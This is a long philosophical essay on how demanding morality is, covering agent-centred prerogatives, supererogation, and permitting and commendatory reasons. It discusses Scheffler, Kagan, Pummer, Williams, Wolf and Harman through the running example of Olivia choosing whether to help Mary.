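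To use invented numbers, if helping would make you 1 unit worse off, neither reason might be stronger as long as the benefit to others is between 5 and 20 units. Within that range, you may help or decline. This could explain why a small change in the benefit makes no difference. Muñoz calls this relation parity, which means that the options are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Someone who can't rank tea and coffee may still be unable to rank them after the coffee is slightly improved. If the two had been exactly equal, the improvement would have made the coffee better than the tea.

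Parfit's view has several problems. It gives people a genuine choice only if the reasons themselves lack exact weights. People plausibly can't weigh these reasons exactly, but that would show only that they often can't tell what they have to do. Hurka and Shubert ask whether people would really have no such choices if reasons turned out to have exact weights. It is strange for Olivia's freedom to keep her kidneys to depend on that.

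On this view, some sacrifices are also wrong. Suppose you could give nine units of good to yourself or ten to a stranger. Your impartial reason slightly favours the stranger, but your reason to look after yourself strongly favours taking the nine. If the second reason is clearly stronger, giving the stranger the ten is wrong, even though it does the most good. If the weights are imprecise, you may choose either option in more cases, but when either reason is clearly stronger, you must still act on it.

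Finally, within the range of choice, helping is no longer better than refusing, all things considered. Muñoz accepts that such views must slightly revise the idea of supererogation, so that a supererogatory act need only be morally better. Other philosophers who rely on requiring reasons, including Douglas Portmore and Elizabeth Harman, add a second stage that separates what morality permits from what a person has most reason to do. Permitting reasons seem the simpler solution, because they can make helping optional while leaving it better.

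### Giving up more than others gain

People also seem free to favour others over themselves. Suppose Olivia could spend an afternoon producing either ten units of good for herself or nine for Mary. Consequentialism requires her to take the ten, but hardly anybody would think she acts wrongly if she lets Mary have the nine. Michael Slote drew attention to this second permission in the 1980s. It has limits too, because it seems wrong to give up something enormous so that somebody else can have something trivial.

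Scheffler's prerogative doesn't cover such cases, because it permits Olivia to do what is best overall or to favour herself, and here the same option does both. His explanation of the prerogative doesn't help either. He bases it on the fact that people care more about their own good than an impartial observer would, which can hardly explain why they may give it less weight than it deserves.

Views that use only requiring reasons have trouble with these cases as well. Olivia's reason to look after herself and her reason to promote everyone's good both favour taking the ten units herself, so nothing favours giving Mary the nine. Some philosophers avoid this problem by holding that moral reasons concern only the good of other people. A defender of permitting reasons can add a permission to give your own good less weight than other people's. This fits what most people believe, but it needs a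 separate justification and a limit on how much less weight you may give. For example, you might be free to prefer one unit of a stranger's good to two of your own, and one unit of your child's good to three or four of your own.

### Should the multiplier rise with the stakes?

Using a single value of M for every choice gives results that many people would reject. Suppose a stranger's life is worth 20 times as much as your legs. If you may keep your legs and let the stranger die, M must be at least 20. But then you may also refuse to put up with a headache that would spare 20 strangers the same headache. Many people would accept your keeping your legs but think it selfish to refuse the headache. Lowering M to 5 gives a better result about headaches, but then you would have to give up your legs to save the stranger.

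Mulgan (1997), in *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory*, objects to Scheffler's account and proposes a prerogative without a fixed proportion between costs and reasons. In a common version of this idea, the multiplier M rises with the cost to the agent. You might have to put up with a headache once the benefit to others reached five times the cost, but not have to give up your legs or your life until it reached 20 or 30 times the cost. Some costs might be so great that no benefit could make bearing them a duty; the usual example is being tortured to death. Scheffler had already asked whether there are sacrifices morality can never require, but he left that question open as well.

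A rising multiplier fits judgments about particular cases better than a fixed one. It also explains the difference between Olivia's giving up an afternoon and giving up a kidney, without making the afternoon worthless. But Scheffler already needed one number that nobody had derived, and a rising multiplier needs a number for every size of cost. We could choose these numbers to fit our intuitions about headaches and legs, but then we couldn't use the multiplier to defend those intuitions against someone like Singer, who thinks they are too lenient.

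Pummer and others would also give a cost more weight the more a person has already sacrificed. This is a separate proposal, because a headache could be just as bad as before and still count for more when the person has already given a great deal.

### Why your own interests should count for more

Kagan's main complaint is that philosophers accept permissions of this sort almost without argument. He thinks that their matching our intuitions is some evidence for them, but not a justification. An adequate defence has to explain why you may sometimes refuse to do the most good, why you must sometimes do it, and why you may do it even when you don't have to. Many arguments explain one of these by ruling out another.

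Scheffler's argument begins from Bernard Williams's objection that utilitarianism requires people to drop the projects they have built their lives around whenever the sum of everybody's interests comes out against them. Williams called this an attack on their integrity. Scheffler points out that nearly every moral theory requires people to abandon their projects if things get bad enough. Consequentialism differs in letting them care for their projects only in strict proportion to the projects' value from an impartial standpoint, and people don't care about things in that way. Olivia cares about the quilt because it is hers, and she would go on caring about it if she learned that somebody else's was better.

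A moral theory can take account of people's special concern for their own projects in two ways. One is to weigh the hardship of giving up a project with all other harms and benefits, and then require whatever lets the most people carry out their plans successfully. A consequentialist can do this, and can claim to take people's projects more seriously than anyone else does. The other, which Scheffler calls the liberation strategy, gives people a prerogative to act on that special concern, within limits, even when the impartial total favors doing something else. Scheffler thinks the choice between the two may depend on a person's ultimate moral attitudes, and he claims only that the prerogative is one rational response to the way people are.

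Kagan doesn't think Scheffler has shown even that much. People don't usually act for the greater good, but that isn't a reason to say they needn't, since morality shouldn't permit things merely because people would do them anyway. And if it is important to respect the independence of a person's point of view, it is unclear why a limited prerogative is enough. Olivia may care about her quilt more than ten times as much as an impartial observer would, and only egoism would let her act on all of that concern. Scheffler concedes that his argument doesn't rule out egoism, and says that what is wrong with egoism is outside his inquiry.

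This is a serious gap because it concerns the size of M. Scheffler's argument supports, at most, setting M above 1. It gives no reason to prefer 10 to 2 or 100, or even to think that M has a limit. Kagan suggests two ways to strengthen the argument. One is to claim that a duty always to promote the good would not motivate people as a genuine duty must. The other is to appeal to the value of commitments and close relationships, which might not survive if people had to justify them impartially. He isn't sure that either would work, and ends by suggesting that the intuition behind the whole enterprise may be mistaken.

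Garrett Cullity argues that a morality without such permissions undermines itself. Suppose it is wrong for Olivia to spend $1,000 on her own pleasures when she could give it away. If she gives it away, the recipients may spend it on their own pleasures, which would be wrong by the same standard. Yet surely she can't have a duty to help people do wrong. Richard Arneson replies that giving the money away would still do more good, because a pleasure is good for the person who has it even if they came by it wrongly, and the money will do more for people who are poorer than Olivia. The reply seems sufficient, because a consequentialist cares about how much good Olivia's gift does, not whether the recipients act rightly.

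### Killing for an inheritance

Kagan's other objection is that the prerogative permits too much. It depends on how much other people lose, not on whether you cause the loss or fail to prevent it. Most people believe they needn't pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. Suppose that $10,000 is worth 1 unit to you and that a life is worth 1,000. You may keep the money only if M is at least 1,000. But then you may also kill your rich uncle to inherit $10,000, since he loses 1,000 units and you would otherwise lose 1. If we lower M enough to forbid the killing, you have to pay to save the stranger. Consequentialism, though demanding, does forbid killing people when the overall result is worse.

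Scheffler answered this in 1992, first pointing out that the two cases are less similar than they look. A fairer comparison would be a case where you could pay $10,000 to stop somebody else from murdering your uncle, and it is less obvious that you may refuse. Losing money you have also usually hurts more than going without money you never had, and money you get by killing comes with fear, shame and the risk of prison, so for a normal person, not killing the uncle is hardly a sacrifice. Similarly, sending starving people enough food to save them costs a great deal, while not sending them poisoned food costs nothing.

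This reply seems to make the uncle's safety depend on his nephew's conscience. A nephew who felt no guilt and expected to escape punishment would lose more by sparing his uncle than one with scruples would, so the prerogative would permit only the first to kill him. Scheffler doubts that killing would really be in such a person's interests. He also argues that a world in which people routinely killed for personal gain would be far worse than one in which they merely failed to give away large sums. But a single killing would not create that world, and the formula applies to acts one at a time. To use this argument, Scheffler would have to apply the prerogative to general rules instead, and he grants that the argument would need much more detail to be persuasive.

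His other proposal changes the prerogative so that you may favour your own interests only if doing so doesn't harm others. This forbids killing the uncle for money. It still permits harming someone when that would produce the best outcome overall, because Scheffler rejects the usual deontological rule against it. He favoured this "no-harm" version in his 1977 dissertation but then dropped it, because he thought any reason for it would also support the full deontological rule. By 1992 he had changed his mind again. Prohibitions on harm are easier to teach and obey than duties to prevent it, and he thought this could justify forbidding harm for personal gain without showing that harm is wrong when it does the most good.

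Most deontologists take a simpler approach, accepting the permission not to help and adding a separate, much stronger duty not to harm. This gives the right answer about the uncle, but they have to explain why a cost to you counts against the duty to help and not against the duty not to harm. Perhaps it counts against both, but the duty not to harm usually outweighs it. The cost could then still make the difference in a close case. Suppose you may kill an innocent person only if doing so saves at least 100 strangers. If you were one of the people in danger, you might need to save slightly fewer. Many people find that repugnant and say that your own interests can never help to justify killing. Yet some of them would let you kill a man who is falling towards you and will crush you, even though he is as innocent as you are.

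### Owning your body and your time

The idea that you own your body and your time might answer both of Kagan's objections. Fiona Woollard argues that if you had to give these things up whenever somebody else would gain slightly more from them, they would be no more yours than anyone else's. This explains why a cost to you can defeat a duty to help when the same cost to a stranger wouldn't. It also explains why the permission has limits. You may keep your kidney even if another person needs it more, because it is yours, but you have no such claim to your uncle's life, or to his money while he is alive.

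Muñoz would go further and base every such permission on rights, with no separate permission to avoid costs. He objects that Pummer leaves it unclear why you may not steal a stranger's kidney to save your own life. Pummer allows that you might roll a boulder onto a stranger's hand if that were an unavoidable side effect of saving yourself. If the cost to you can justify crushing the hand, Muñoz sees no reason in Pummer's theory why it couldn't justify taking the kidney. He also borrows a case from Helen Frowe in which a shark chases two people towards an unowned canoe that holds only one, and whoever is left in the water will lose a leg. On Pummer's view, the faster swimmer may take the canoe even if the other needs it more. Frowe thinks the two should ideally toss a coin, and a theory based on ownership can explain why, since neither has a claim to the canoe.

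Kagan would ask whether ownership justifies the permission or only redescribes it. Saying that Olivia's Saturday is hers may just mean that she needn't give it up whenever someone else would benefit more. Ownership seems to offer more of a justification in cases of harm, because it distinguishes, without comparing costs, between keeping your own kidney and taking someone else's. But it can't show how much people may keep. You have to wade into Singer's pond even though the clothes you would ruin are yours. Olivia owns her evenings as well as her kidneys, but most people think a much smaller need could oblige her to give up an evening than a kidney.

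## Personal projects, ordinary comforts and the freedom to choose

It is harder to compare giving up one evening with giving up another than to compare giving up an evening with donating a kidney. Olivia might spend one evening working on the quilt and another watching whatever is on television. Even if she would enjoy both equally, and so would lose as much by missing either, she may feel that the quilt gives her a better reason for not taking Mary to the game.

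### Projects that give a reason to live

In "Persons, Character and Morality" (1981), Bernard Williams wrote about the concerns that propel people through life, and observed that people who have them don't usually ask whether life has a point. He called the deepest of these concerns ground projects. *The Problem of Rational Final Ends* explains that a ground project gives someone's life meaning and a reason to go on with it, and that it may conflict radically with morality. It needn't be selfish, and may even require self-sacrifice. Someone morally required to give up such a project may have to give up what makes them want to go on living.

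Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, distinguishes commitments from tastes. People can be committed to a person, a cause, a career, their own genius or even the pursuit of danger. If somebody could do more good by dropping a project, a utilitarian will say that the calculation already includes the satisfaction he gets from it, and that this satisfaction was too small. Williams thinks this answer is perfectly reasonable for many projects but inadequate for a commitment, because nobody can regard something he has built his life around as one dispensable satisfaction among others. His objection isn't that giving it up would be very unpleasant, since a utilitarian could count that too.

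On this view, the quilt gives Olivia a stronger justification than television only if she is committed to it. The quilt might qualify even if she gives up quilting next year, since Williams says seriousness isn't the same as persistence. A project doesn't have to be impressive either. Williams thought the concerns that keep people going could be "of a relatively everyday kind", so for some people they might include quiet evenings at home with the family.

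Williams's best-known example is a poor test of all this. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, and his wife has to work to support him and their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to another young chemist, who is likely to pursue the research with more zeal. Williams thinks utilitarianism plainly tells George to accept, and that this is the wrong answer.

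The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that George thinks it would be wrong to accept the job, not just that he may refuse it, because nobody should help to develop such weapons. Somebody who agrees with him may therefore be agreeing that there is a duty not to take part, which has no bearing on how much good people may leave undone for their own projects. The job is also an odd example of a sacrifice, since George and his family would be better off in most ordinary respects if he took it.

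In a master's thesis, Marshall (2025) interprets Williams in a way that fits George better. On this reading, Williams objects that utilitarianism alienates people from their own ethical judgements about their projects and relationships. Private desires would then be irrelevant, so the objection would give no support to somebody who would just rather sew.

The encyclopedia's own view is that we don't need life-defining projects to complain that morality demands too much. A theory can seem too demanding just because it forbids watching television for an evening whenever you could do more good at a food bank. That seems right, but it shows only that ordinary comforts can justify declining to help. Williams could still be right that a commitment justifies declining when far more is at stake.

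### Wolf's moral saints

Susan Wolf's essay "Moral Saints" (1982) is more about what is worth caring about than what people happen to care about. She imagines a person whose every action is as morally good as possible. Someone who spends all day feeding the hungry or raising money for them has no time to read novels, learn the oboe or get better at tennis. Nobody needs any one of these to live well, but Wolf thinks a life with none of them would be strangely barren. She concludes that it would not be especially good or rational for people to aim at moral perfection.

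Robert Adams replied in "Saints" (1984) that real saints are not like the ones Wolf describes. People found Francis of Assisi and Gandhi fascinating, and their lives do not seem barren. Albert Schweitzer spent time playing the piano while he worked as a doctor in Africa, though he could presumably have done something morally weightier. Adams thinks Wolf has described a person with the greatest possible devotion to morality, and that sainthood is something different and largely religious. In "What Moral Saints Look Like" (2009), Vanessa Carbonell uses the example of Paul Farmer, a doctor who devoted his career to treating poor patients in Haiti and elsewhere, to argue that a life can be outstandingly good morally without being unattractive to the person living it.

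These replies make sainthood more appealing, but the example of Schweitzer's piano supports Wolf's view, because it suggests that even a saint needs something besides good works. The more serious limitation, which Wolf largely accepts, is that she judges moral perfection from outside morality and doesn't claim that morality requires less than we thought. A strict consequentialist could agree that playing the oboe is a real excellence and still say it is wrong to practise while people are hungry. To get from Wolf's view to a moral permission, we need a further argument that morality itself must leave room for these other excellences.

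### What help is for

Garrett Cullity's argument about the $1,000 gift can be read as an attempt to justify keeping some goods for ourselves. We help people not only to keep them alive but also so that they can have friends, music and time to rest, and part of the value of money or medicine is that it makes such things possible. If these goods are important enough that we must help others to get them, it would be strange if it were always wrong to have them ourselves. Violetta Igneski similarly argues that because the duty to aid others includes giving them the chance to pursue projects that enrich their lives, we must be allowed to pursue such projects too. Archer (2016) endorses her argument in *Supererogation, Sacrifice and The Limits of Duty*.

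Arneson replies to Cullity that a pleasure can be good for someone even if it is wrong to have it, and this reply also works against Igneski. A duty to give others the chance to pursue their projects shows that those projects are valuable, but it can still be wrong to keep something valuable when another person needs it more. So neither argument shows that a consequentialist contradicts herself by telling Olivia to give up the quilt.

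The arguments do show that comforts count for something. If a charity lets an exhausted mother sit down for an evening, we count her rest among the good things the charity has done, so we cannot consistently say that an evening's rest is worth nothing to Olivia. But this gives her evening only the same weight as anyone else's. The extra weight that a prerogative gives to a person's own interests would need further justification.

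### Cost, burden and difficulty

People use "cost" for several different things. In the formula with the multiplier, the cost of helping is how much worse off you would be overall than if you had done something else. Pummer (2025), in *Compensated Altruism and Moral Autonomy*, uses "burden" for something that is bad for you in itself, whether or not anything makes up for it. A bruised arm is a burden even if you bruised it while saving your own life and are better off overall.

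Fiona Woollard and Brian McElwee both wrote about difficulty in 2016, and Archer credits McElwee with the point that a morality might be demanding because it is difficult, apart from how much it requires people to give up. Suppose Olivia dreads ringing a grieving neighbour she hardly knows. The call is difficult, but it takes five minutes and she will be glad she made it. Setting up a monthly donation of $200 takes no courage, but it leaves her poorer every month. Difficulty may also be a reason to excuse people for refusing, without showing that they were permitted to refuse. If the neighbour had been in danger and Olivia couldn't bring herself to ring, we might not blame her but still think she should have rung.

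A person can also make a sacrifice in one respect and still be better off overall. Lionel Messi left Argentina at twelve to join Barcelona's youth team, and later said that leaving his family had been a sacrifice. His description makes sense even if the move improved his life overall, because success at football doesn't replace time with one's family. Carbonell calls this kind of loss a sacrifice because nothing directly makes up for it. Archer reserves "self-sacrifice" for cases where the person ends up worse off overall.

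### Whether optional good has to cost anything

Many philosophers think a supererogatory act is not a duty because it involves sacrifice. Archer traces this view to what he calls the No Cost Principle. Roughly, if one act is morally better than another and requires no more sacrifice from you, you may not do the worse one. It follows that any supererogatory act must require more sacrifice than some permitted alternative, because otherwise it would be a duty. The principle seems obvious when you can save a life by pressing a button.

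Archer thinks the No Cost Principle gives the wrong results for people who enjoy helping. An anonymous Londoner known as the Free Help Guy offers free help online. He has helped one man find his estranged father and several other people find jobs, and says he gets more out of it than anyone. Archer compares him with an invented character, No Help Nigel, who finds helping people even more boring than daytime television. Suppose each has a free afternoon and could either help someone or watch dull television. Under the principle, the Free Help Guy has to help, because he would enjoy it more, but Nigel may watch television. Archer thinks it is unfair that Nigel should be excused from helping because he is less kind.

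The problem extends beyond small favours. Samuel and Pearl Oliner studied people who had helped Jews escape the Nazis, and found that many said they could not have forgiven themselves if they had refused. Many also reported satisfaction from helping. If helping left such people better off than refusing would have, the No Cost Principle implies that they had a duty to help because of their consciences.

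A defender of the No Cost Principle could accept this and say that morally exceptional people do have more duties because they expect more of themselves. Archer replies with one of Wolf's characters, the Rational Saint, who gets no pleasure from doing good but does it anyway through strength of will. He compares her with a weak-willed person who feels a warm glow whenever she helps but often fails to help. The principle requires more of the weak-willed person, even though the Rational Saint expects more of herself.

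Archer argues that duty has limits because people need space to choose and pursue their own projects, including projects that aren't best for them. The Free Help Guy would do nothing wrong if he wrote a novel or collected stamps instead of helping people. This explanation is convincing for the novel but less so for the dull television, which isn't anyone's project and which he wouldn't enjoy. Perhaps the freedom to choose includes the freedom to waste some afternoons, but then it needs a justification other than the importance of having projects.

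Benn (2017), in *Supererogation, Optionality and Cost*, still gives cost a role, but a smaller one. For her, the bare minimum is whichever permitted act costs the agent least, and a supererogatory act has to cost more than that or risk doing so. The extra cost can be small. If you find £20 that you may keep and you give £10 of it to charity, you are better off than before, but you have £10 less than you could have had. Benn leaves moral pleasure out of the calculation. Enjoying work at a soup kitchen because it does people good doesn't reduce its cost to you, though enjoying it because your friends work there does. So the Free Help Guy can go beyond duty however much he likes being kind.

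Benn applies her view to a version of Olivia's case. Olivia finds a baseball ticket that she can't use and whose owner can't be traced. She can drop it in a nearby bin or give it to Mary, who is standing beside her. Benn thinks that Olivia may do either, and that giving Mary the ticket isn't supererogatory because it costs no more than throwing it away. This is hard to accept. Some people will say that Olivia has to give Mary the ticket, as the No Cost Principle implies. But if she may throw it away, then giving it to Mary is better than a permitted alternative and isn't required, so it meets the usual definition of supererogation. Benn's account also doesn't settle when Olivia may refuse to help. Benn says it takes no position on how we decide which acts are permitted, and uses cost only to sort those acts afterward.

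### When helping would leave you better off

Pummer approaches the question from the other side, by looking for cases where you may refuse to help even though helping would be better for you overall. He calls this kind of help compensated altruism and gives three examples:

- **Career Choice:** you can spend decades working in medicine or in music. You would enjoy both equally, but medicine pays far more, so it would be better for you overall. You would also save many lives.
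- **Social Entrepreneurship:** you are a musician who could take two years off to set up a company that greatly improves the delivery of medicine in developing countries. You wouldn't enjoy the work, but you would make a lot of money, save many lives and be able to go back to music afterwards.
- **Upgraded Arms:** a collapsing building is about to crush a stranger, and you can save them only by putting your arms under the rubble. You would lose your arms but immediately get robotic ones that are stronger, more dexterous and free of arthritis.

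Pummer thinks you may refuse in all three cases. The multiplier M can't explain this, because the net cost here is negative. A larger M only makes it more negative, so you would have to help whatever the value of M.

He considers five other explanations and rejects them all as incomplete or mistaken.

| Possible explanation | Pummer's objection |
| --- | --- |
| You can't be sure that you will come out ahead | You are certain in these examples. Even with an 80% chance of $100 million and a 20% chance of barely more than music pays, you may refuse to start the company |
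| Helping is psychologically difficult | You may still refuse after accidentally taking a drug that makes it easy |
| Helping involves burdens | You may still refuse if the burdens are tiny, as long as the choice makes a big difference to your life |
| Helping interferes with your projects | You may still refuse if it interferes with none of them |
| You would prefer not to help | If you could save a stranger from a falling boulder by pressing a button, merely preferring not to press it would not entitle you to refuse |

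The objections about difficulty, burdens and projects each use a case where that feature is absent but you may still refuse. They show that the permission to refuse doesn't depend on that feature alone, though the feature could still strengthen it. The objection about preferences shows that an interest can be too trivial to justify anything, even if the person really has it.

All of this depends on Pummer being right that you may refuse. Joe Horton defends the principle that you ought to spare someone significant harm if you can do so at no cost to yourself or others and without breaking any moral constraint. If "cost" means net cost, his principle requires the musician to retrain as a doctor. Pummer uses the examples to reject the principle, but a supporter of Horton could keep it and deny that you may refuse in these cases. That is probably hardest to deny in Career Choice, since few people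 believe that musicians act wrongly by not going into medicine. Upgraded Arms is less clear, because reluctance to lose one's arms may reflect a worry that the new ones will not be as good.

Another explanation of the examples is that there is no requiring reason to help distant strangers, so the musician has nothing to justify. Pummer replies with a case in which someone is drowning thousands of miles away, you can press a button that drops a life buoy within their reach, and nobody else who could help will. He thinks you have to press it, even at a significant sacrifice. If so, distance doesn't remove the requiring reason, and the musician must have some permitting reason that stops the requiring reason from making medicine a duty.

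### Choosing between different kinds of value

Pummer proposes that people have permitting reasons based on autonomy, which protect their freedom to choose how their own lives go. On his Feature Choice View, you have such a reason if and only if your options differ in their valuable features, at least when nobody's rights are at stake. A feature is valuable if it is in some sense appropriate to value, promote, honour or admire it. It needn't be morally valuable. Pummer cites Wolf here and gives examples such as creativity, taste, wealth and health. Music offers opportunities for creativity that medicine lacks, so you may choose music even if medicine would be better for you and for everyone else.

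The permitting reason is stronger when the options differ more, in kind and in amount. Decades of medicine differ from decades of music far more than an hour of one differs from an hour of the other. The reason is also stronger the more you favour the features of the option you choose, which can range from choosing it partly because of them to making them your life's work. A large difference can give you a strong reason even if you hardly favour either option, but no amount of favouring will give you a significant reason if the difference is tiny.

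This explains why a dislike of pressing the button, however strong, does not justify leaving it alone. Leaving it alone has no valuable feature that pressing it lacks, so you have no permitting reason. The same reasoning means that you must save the child in Singer's pond, since the difference in value between clean and muddy shoes is too small to justify letting the child drown.

Pummer tests the view on altered versions of his own examples. Suppose you could save the stranger by pressing a button that painlessly removed your arms and instantly replaced them with identical ones, and you didn't mind which pair you had. He thinks you would have to press it. Or suppose that two careers would be the same for you except that you would wear red-tinted glasses in one and green-tinted glasses in the other, and you didn't mind which. If only the green career saved lives, you would have to choose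 it, because the choice would hardly change your life even though it would affect decades of it.

The view gives autonomy special weight only in a person's own life. Suppose you are driving to an interview for a career in music, which you mildly prefer to medicine. You can save a life by donating $1, but only if you slow down and miss the interview. Pummer imagines that this is the only chance to help you will ever have, and he thinks you may drive on. If you were instead driving a stranger to their interview, and they had the same mild preference, you would have to slow down.

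On this view, a life's work therefore counts for much more than an evening's television, though television counts for something. Olivia's quilt is harder to weigh. An evening's sewing takes no longer than an evening's television, so the difference in amount is small in both cases. She cares more about the quilt, which gives it more weight, but Pummer offers no way of measuring either factor. He also doesn't say whether to compare one evening's sewing with one baseball game or to treat the evening as part of a year's work. Olivia has only a weak reason to stay in if missing a night delays the quilt by a day, but a stronger one if it means missing an exhibition deadline.

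Personal projects matter here too, although Pummer denies that they are the whole explanation. He allows that you might have to start the company if it would also make you much happier and healthier and bring you many deep friendships. But if music were your only passion and you could never go back to it, he thinks you could refuse no matter how much better off the company would make you. His view is close to what Williams said about commitments, but has the advantage of also giving some protection to people who aren't committed to anything in particular.

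Pummer also mentions an "elitist" addition to the view that makes the permitting reason stronger when the features are objectively more valuable. Writing poetry would then provide a stronger permitting reason than playing pushpin, a children's game. With this addition, Olivia could defend the quilt as a better use of an evening than television, even if she enjoyed television more. Without it, someone who cared deeply about a television series might have as strong a reason to stay in as Olivia.

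The view doesn't explain why a difference in valuable features should give anyone a permission. Pummer describes two possible explanations and defends neither. One bases moral freedom on people's rights over their bodies and belongings. The other appeals to the value of being able to choose between options without morality requiring either one. He thinks the second looks like wishful thinking, since a permission could be good to have even if we don't have it, though he suspects there may be more to the idea. Kagan's demand for a justification has therefore not been met. Pummer's account describes which choices seem to be protected better than the multiplier does, but it rests on the same kind of intuition.

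Olivia may not need to justify turning down the game at all. Pummer considers someone who gives baseball tickets to new neighbours and enjoys giving them away more than they would have enjoyed going. He doubts there is any requiring reason to do such a small kindness. If there is none, Olivia doesn't need a commitment to quilting, or even a good programme on television, to justify staying at home.

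## Choosing when both helping and not helping are permitted

Suppose Olivia finishes the quilt and joins a choir that rehearses on Saturdays, when the food bank also needs volunteers. A day at the food bank would do 9 units of good for other people, and a day's singing is worth 5 units to her. She has made no promises, nobody will starve if she stays away, and her own interests carry enough extra weight that she may do either. The multiplier that gives her interests this extra weight determines only what she may do, so it can't help her choose between the two.

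Some philosophers think Olivia's reasons leave the choice open. Others think there may still be one option she ought to take, but disagree about which. If she has more reason to sing, then perhaps the soldier who fell on the grenade had more reason to stay where he was, and his heroism was irrational.

### Leaving the choice to Olivia

In 1975 Joseph Raz proposed that people sometimes have an exclusionary permission, which is a permission to disregard certain reasons when deciding what to do. Suppose Olivia's ordinary reasons, which include the need for food parcels and her enjoyment of singing, together favour the food bank. An exclusionary permission is second-order because it concerns those reasons, and it allows her not to act on them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the permission typically rests on the value of pursuing your own goals, and the reasons you may disregard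 are typically about other people's good. Olivia goes beyond duty if she may disregard those reasons but acts on them anyway.

On this view, Olivia decides how much the food bank counts. The view doesn't make heroism irrational, since the soldier did what the balance of his reasons favoured and chose not to use his permission to do otherwise.

Jonathan Dancy objected in 1988 that the appeal to autonomy begs the question, because it assumes that a person's own good has a value independent of what she ought to do. David Heyd thought Raz's account made going beyond duty look like turning down an exemption, and so missed what is good about it. Raz could say that exclusionary permissions are what other philosophers call prerogatives, but he would then have to explain why a second-order permission should defeat a stronger first-order reason. Olivia's difficulty is more practical. She already knows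 she may disregard the food bank but wants to think through whether she should, and a permission to stop thinking about it doesn't help her do that.

Raz later defended a different idea, which he called the basic belief. *Beyond Rationalism* (Bridges, 2023) explains that Raz thought people normally find several options supported by reasons, with none supported more strongly than the rest. He used this to argue against the view that people typically choose an action because the strongest reasons support it. If he is right about Olivia's Saturday, she has nothing to disregard, because her reasons don't favour the food bank over her other options.

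The basic belief is plausible about gardening, reading the newspaper and watching television, but it is harder to explain why it holds when one option does far more good than another. The reasons for each option can't happen to be equal, because any small improvement to one would then settle the matter, as it would have with the tea and coffee. Portmore, in *Morality and Practical Reasons* (2021), imagines that Oxfam starts giving each volunteer a delicious cookie. Staying at home to work on a book still seems as reasonable as before.

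Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that require an act and reasons that only justify it could explain this, and he applies it to rationality as well as morality. The good that Olivia could do for others can make it rational for her to give up her singing without making it irrational for her to keep it. A bigger benefit justifies a bigger sacrifice without requiring it, so the soldier and the comrades who stayed where they were all acted rationally. Adding a cookie doesn't change this, because neither choice was irrational to begin with.

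Gert accepts that some powerful people act rationally when they do wrong for their own benefit, because their reasons to help or spare others don't rationally require them to do so. Portmore finds this hard to accept, and many people will agree with him. Gert also gives Olivia the same answer, that both choices are rational, whether the food bank would do 9 units of good or 90, so long as she may still decline. She can't learn from this which choice is better.

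### Reasons that recommend

Another approach leaves Olivia free to rehearse but lets the good she could do count in favour of the food bank. Margaret Little and Coleen Macnamara think that some moral reasons are commendatory, meaning that they recommend an option but leave a person free to choose a less recommended one. A friend who praises a restaurant gives you a reason to eat there, and higher praise gives you a stronger reason, but you owe nobody an explanation if you cook at home. Olivia's reason to volunteer would be commendatory, so volunteering would be the more commendable choice, but she would need no excuse to rehearse.

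Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons similarly describe reasons that give an act moral merit without requiring or justifying it. James Dreier suggested in 2004 that morality might contain two points of view, one of justice and one of beneficence, and that only reasons of justice can require anything. On any of these accounts, the soldier had a very strong reason to fall on the grenade, but his comrades breached no duty by staying back.

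Portmore objects that reasons to help strangers can clearly require us to act. He imagines Fiona, who is about to transfer all her savings online as the down payment on a house. She could instead click a button marked DONATE, which would send the money to Oxfam and might save lives. Most people think she may buy the house. In a second case, either button pays for the house, but clicking DONATE also triggers a gift of the same size from a rich woman, whose money will otherwise burn. Here Fiona has to click DONATE. The strangers' need is the same in both cases, so if it gives her a reason that can require her to act when acting costs her nothing, that reason is more than a recommendation in the first case too.

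One might reply that the need turns into a recommendation once helping becomes expensive. Portmore answers by raising the price of helping gradually, from nothing to ten cents, then twenty, then thirty. The strangers never seem to matter less as the price rises. Instead, Fiona's interest in having a house seems eventually to outweigh or counter a reason that is as strong as ever.

This is a good argument against Dreier's suggestion that beneficence never requires anything. It is a weaker objection to the idea of commendatory reasons, because the same fact can make an act a duty in one case and only recommend it in another. If forwarding an email were enough to feed people at the food bank, their need would make it Olivia's duty to forward it. When helping takes her whole Saturday, her interest in singing keeps it from being a duty, but their need can still recommend going. Other reasons,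 such as the reason to give away baseball tickets as a small kindness, may only ever recommend.

Recommendations come in degrees, so doing 9 units of good is more strongly recommended than doing 4. But Olivia is choosing between the food bank, which is morally recommended, and the choir, which attracts her for reasons other than moral merit. Philosophers who discuss only what is commendable or meritorious don't give her a way to compare the two, all things considered.

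### Mistakes that are not wrong

Elizabeth Harman thinks this overall comparison often has an answer, and that the answer can be that a person ought to help even when helping is not a duty. She calls an act a moral mistake if the person ought not to do it, all things considered, because of moral reasons. In *Morally Permissible Moral Mistakes*, Harman (2016) uses everyday cases to argue that some moral mistakes are permissible, though philosophers have usually assumed that all of them are wrong.

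| Person | What she could do for someone else | What she ought to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amanda, a tired professor with a two-year-old | Spend half an hour at 11pm on the third draft of a student who will lose his scholarship if he fails | Read the draft |
| Betsy, who gets terrible migraines | Hear a six-year-old neighbour sing, when not lying down gives her a one-in-three chance of a migraine | Lie down |
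| Brenda, who has worked for years towards her dream job | Withdraw her application to help a rival who would gain more from the job | Stay in the running |
| Ellen, another tired professor with a two-year-old | Stay up all night to help a student at risk of deportation, or spend half an hour on a different student's draft | Spend the half hour, then sleep |

None of the four women has a duty to help. Amanda has already commented on two drafts, and many professors don't comment on any. She still thinks it over and correctly concludes, "I should do it!" If she had gone to bed instead, she would have made a mistake but done nothing morally wrong.

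Somebody could accept what Harman says about Betsy and Brenda but deny what she says about Amanda. On this view, a person's own interests can make it a mistake to go beyond duty, but other people's interests can never make it a mistake to do only what duty requires. Harman rightly replies that this would be odd. If a headache can determine what Betsy ought to do, a student's whole future should be able to determine what Amanda ought to do. Harman adds that she remembers times when she didn't do something optional and now thinks she chose wrongly.

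It would be morally best for Ellen to stay up all night, but she ought to sleep because she needs to. Harman says the same kind of thing about herself. The morally best thing she could do today might be to walk into a hospital and offer a kidney and part of her liver to save two people, but she shouldn't. So on her view, some heroic acts are mistakes, while others are what the hero ought to do. This seems more sensible than saying that all heroism is irrational or that none of it is.

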